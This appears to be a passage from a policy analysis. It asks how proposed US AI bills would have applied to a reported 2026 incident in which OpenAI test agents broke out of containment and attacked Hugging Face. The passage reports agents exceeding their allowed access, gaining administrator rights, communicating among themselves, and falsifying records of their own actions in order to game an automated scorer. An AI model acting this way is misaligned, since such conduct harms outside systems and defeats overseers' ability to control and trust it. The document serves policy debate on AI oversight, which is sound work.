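But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI had several warnings before July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some and failed to act on others. The 72-hour deadline would depend on which warning gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that it had lost control.

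| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | Report due if this counted |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents were leaving messages for each other, and some had reached the internet without permission | About May 29 |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | June 30 |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server | July 8 |
| July 20 | Agents had probably taken part in the attack on Hugging Face | July 23 |

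This clause could have given officials either a useful warning or information that was already public. A report based on the July 5 discovery would have reached the Under Secretary three days before the break-in at Hugging Face, but one due on July 23 would have come two days after OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI could argue that the earlier events were faults in one server, which it took offline on July 5. It restricted the agents' access and restarted the tests on July 7. The company also reports that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A court would have to decide whether a company "learns" something when its on-call engineers do. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a developer has a reason to keep bad news from them. The Under Secretary could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance with examples, such as any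 case in which an agent gains administrator rights that nobody gave it.

A quick report would also have been partly wrong. OpenAI's first statement described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The bill lets developers correct such mistakes by amending their reports.

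Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself, since the bill lets any member of the public do so. But the Under Secretary has to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest. In July, Hugging Face knew about the attack before the developer did, which is a good reason to require review of victims' reports too.

### Whether anyone could have halted the model

The FRONTIER Act's power to halt a model would have been harder to apply to the breach than its duty to report. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the breach itself fell far below the bill's thresholds. The Secretary could still have based the finding on what the agents might do next, because agents that can take over a technology company's servers may be able to take over a hospital's. OpenAI, which described its models as "hyperfocused" on passing a test, could have answered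 that they had no reason to attack a hospital.

OpenAI would have contained most of the danger by the time the two sides had this argument. It blocked the test on July 20, had shut down the known work involving that family of models by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. An order could still have helped by letting the government set the conditions for restarting, which OpenAI set for itself. It could also have added an outside check, which might have caught a leftover version of the model before OpenAI found it and shut it down on July 29.

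The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, has a low threshold for action but narrow coverage. A model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend is enough to meet the threshold, even if nobody is hurt. But unless CISA changed the definitions, the Act would exclude the research model, because OpenAI did not offer it to others, and arguably GPT-5.6, because it had no sales the year before.

CISA could not remove the second obstacle by redefining those terms. The bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Government lawyers could argue that the test ended at the edge of OpenAI's systems, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the agents were still working on their test problems when they attacked Hugging Face. A judge could reasonably accept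 either argument.

California's SB 53 was already in force, but it counts loss of control only when someone is killed or physically injured. The state would have had to rely on a clause that requires both that a model deceive its developer and that the risk of catastrophe be materially greater. METR provides some evidence of deception. Agents worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated. OpenAI could say that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its security staff. California's attorney general could also have asked whether OpenAI had followed its published safety framework, but no state official could have halted the model.

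Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to go to a federal judge. Evidence of the breach would have been easier to present than a forecast of harm, because OpenAI had admitted what its models did. But Anthropic's proposals describe a power to block or reverse the deployment of unsafe models, so a judge could have restricted GPT-5.6 and still left the research model, which caused most of the harm, in use inside OpenAI.

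### Why the department mattered less than the text

Moving these powers between departments would have barely changed the outcome. If Homeland Security had held the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, its Secretary would have faced the same $1 billion threshold. If Commerce had administered the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have faced the same doubts about tests and unreleased models. A law that combined the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use with the AI Kill Switch Act's low threshold would have let either department act on July 20, and perhaps on July 5.

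Such a law would need mild remedies as well as severe ones. OpenAI's records show at least three earlier warnings in about six weeks, and other developers have probably had similar events that they have not published. An official who shut down a model after each such event would stop much safety testing. The AI Kill Switch Act's milder measures would suit these cases better. After the July 5 discovery, an official might have let OpenAI continue its other work but kept the hacking tests paused until an outsider had checked the repairs.

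The choice of department would matter more in the investigation. A cybersecurity agency would be better at tracing the agents' path through Hugging Face's network, while CAISI's testers would be better at examining why the model behaved as it did.

### The investigation afterwards

OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. METR's report gives the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records METR reviewed date from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 as the start. The review did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from what they published.

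METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its own conclusions, but acknowledged that while drafting and editing it had considered whether a harsh experience would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. An investigator with a legal right of access would worry about this much less. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs that right and let the Under Secretary require a new assessment by an IVO after such an incident.

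Such work is slow for the bill's emergency timetable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on July 21, it would have lapsed by September 4. OpenAI and METR published their reports on August 26, which would have left nine days to use them in a final order.

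### One authority or several

Supporters of a single authority can point to how long it took to connect the evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17, but did not realize for three days that they were investigating the same attack. They found out when OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's server name had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. An office with technical reports from both companies might have connected the two investigations sooner. If Hugging Face had reported to CISA and OpenAI to Commerce, each agency would have had only one company's evidence.

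A single authority can also decide faster. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to consult two other officials might add an hour or several days, depending on whether they agree. Separate agencies could issue conflicting orders, such as one telling a company to delete a dangerous model that another needs preserved as evidence.

The case for several authorities starts with OpenAI's mistake. On June 27 its on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody with a separate duty to check that judgment overruled it. A single federal office could make the same error, and in July CAISI was losing its second director of the year. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its technical defenses, which it now wants to be independent so that one failure does not defeat them all. The breach also supports having several authorities because Hugging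 Face's security team caught the agents while OpenAI was still unaware of them.

These arguments concern different tasks, so Congress could accept both. Matching reports is easier if they all arrive in one place, while a second agency with the power to act protects against a first one that misjudges the danger or is unwilling to respond. One office could receive every report and pass it on within hours to CISA, CAISI and the states. Any of them could then ask for a short pause, and one official would settle conflicts between their requests. In July, though, more agencies would have sped up the response only if one of them had received the early warnings, because most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

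### What lawmakers wanted to change

The two main House bills reached the public on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but their drafters had done most of the work before it. The published text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, the last day of the break-in, before the public knew about it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) nevertheless introduced the bill by mentioning the breach, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, soon used the breach to argue for it. In August he argued that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). However, the bill excludes structured testing, so it would still be unclear whether it could be used against a similar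 breach.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam made the clearest proposal to change a bill because of the breach. He wanted the FRONTIER Act to address containment, and he wanted a committee to take up and amend the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

How much a containment clause would help depends on its wording. If it only required developers to describe their precautions, OpenAI could have complied before the breach by describing a test environment it believed was highly isolated. A stronger clause would require outsiders to try to break out of the environment before the developer tested a dangerous model there. It could also require the developer to stop a test when an agent reached the internet without permission, and to resume only after someone outside the testing team agreed.

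The AI Kill Switch Act needs different changes. Its exclusion for tests has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behavior in order to find it, and they might test less if they had to report every instance. Congress could keep the exclusion for behavior that stays inside the test environment and drop it once a model reaches anyone else's systems. Congress would also have to extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally.
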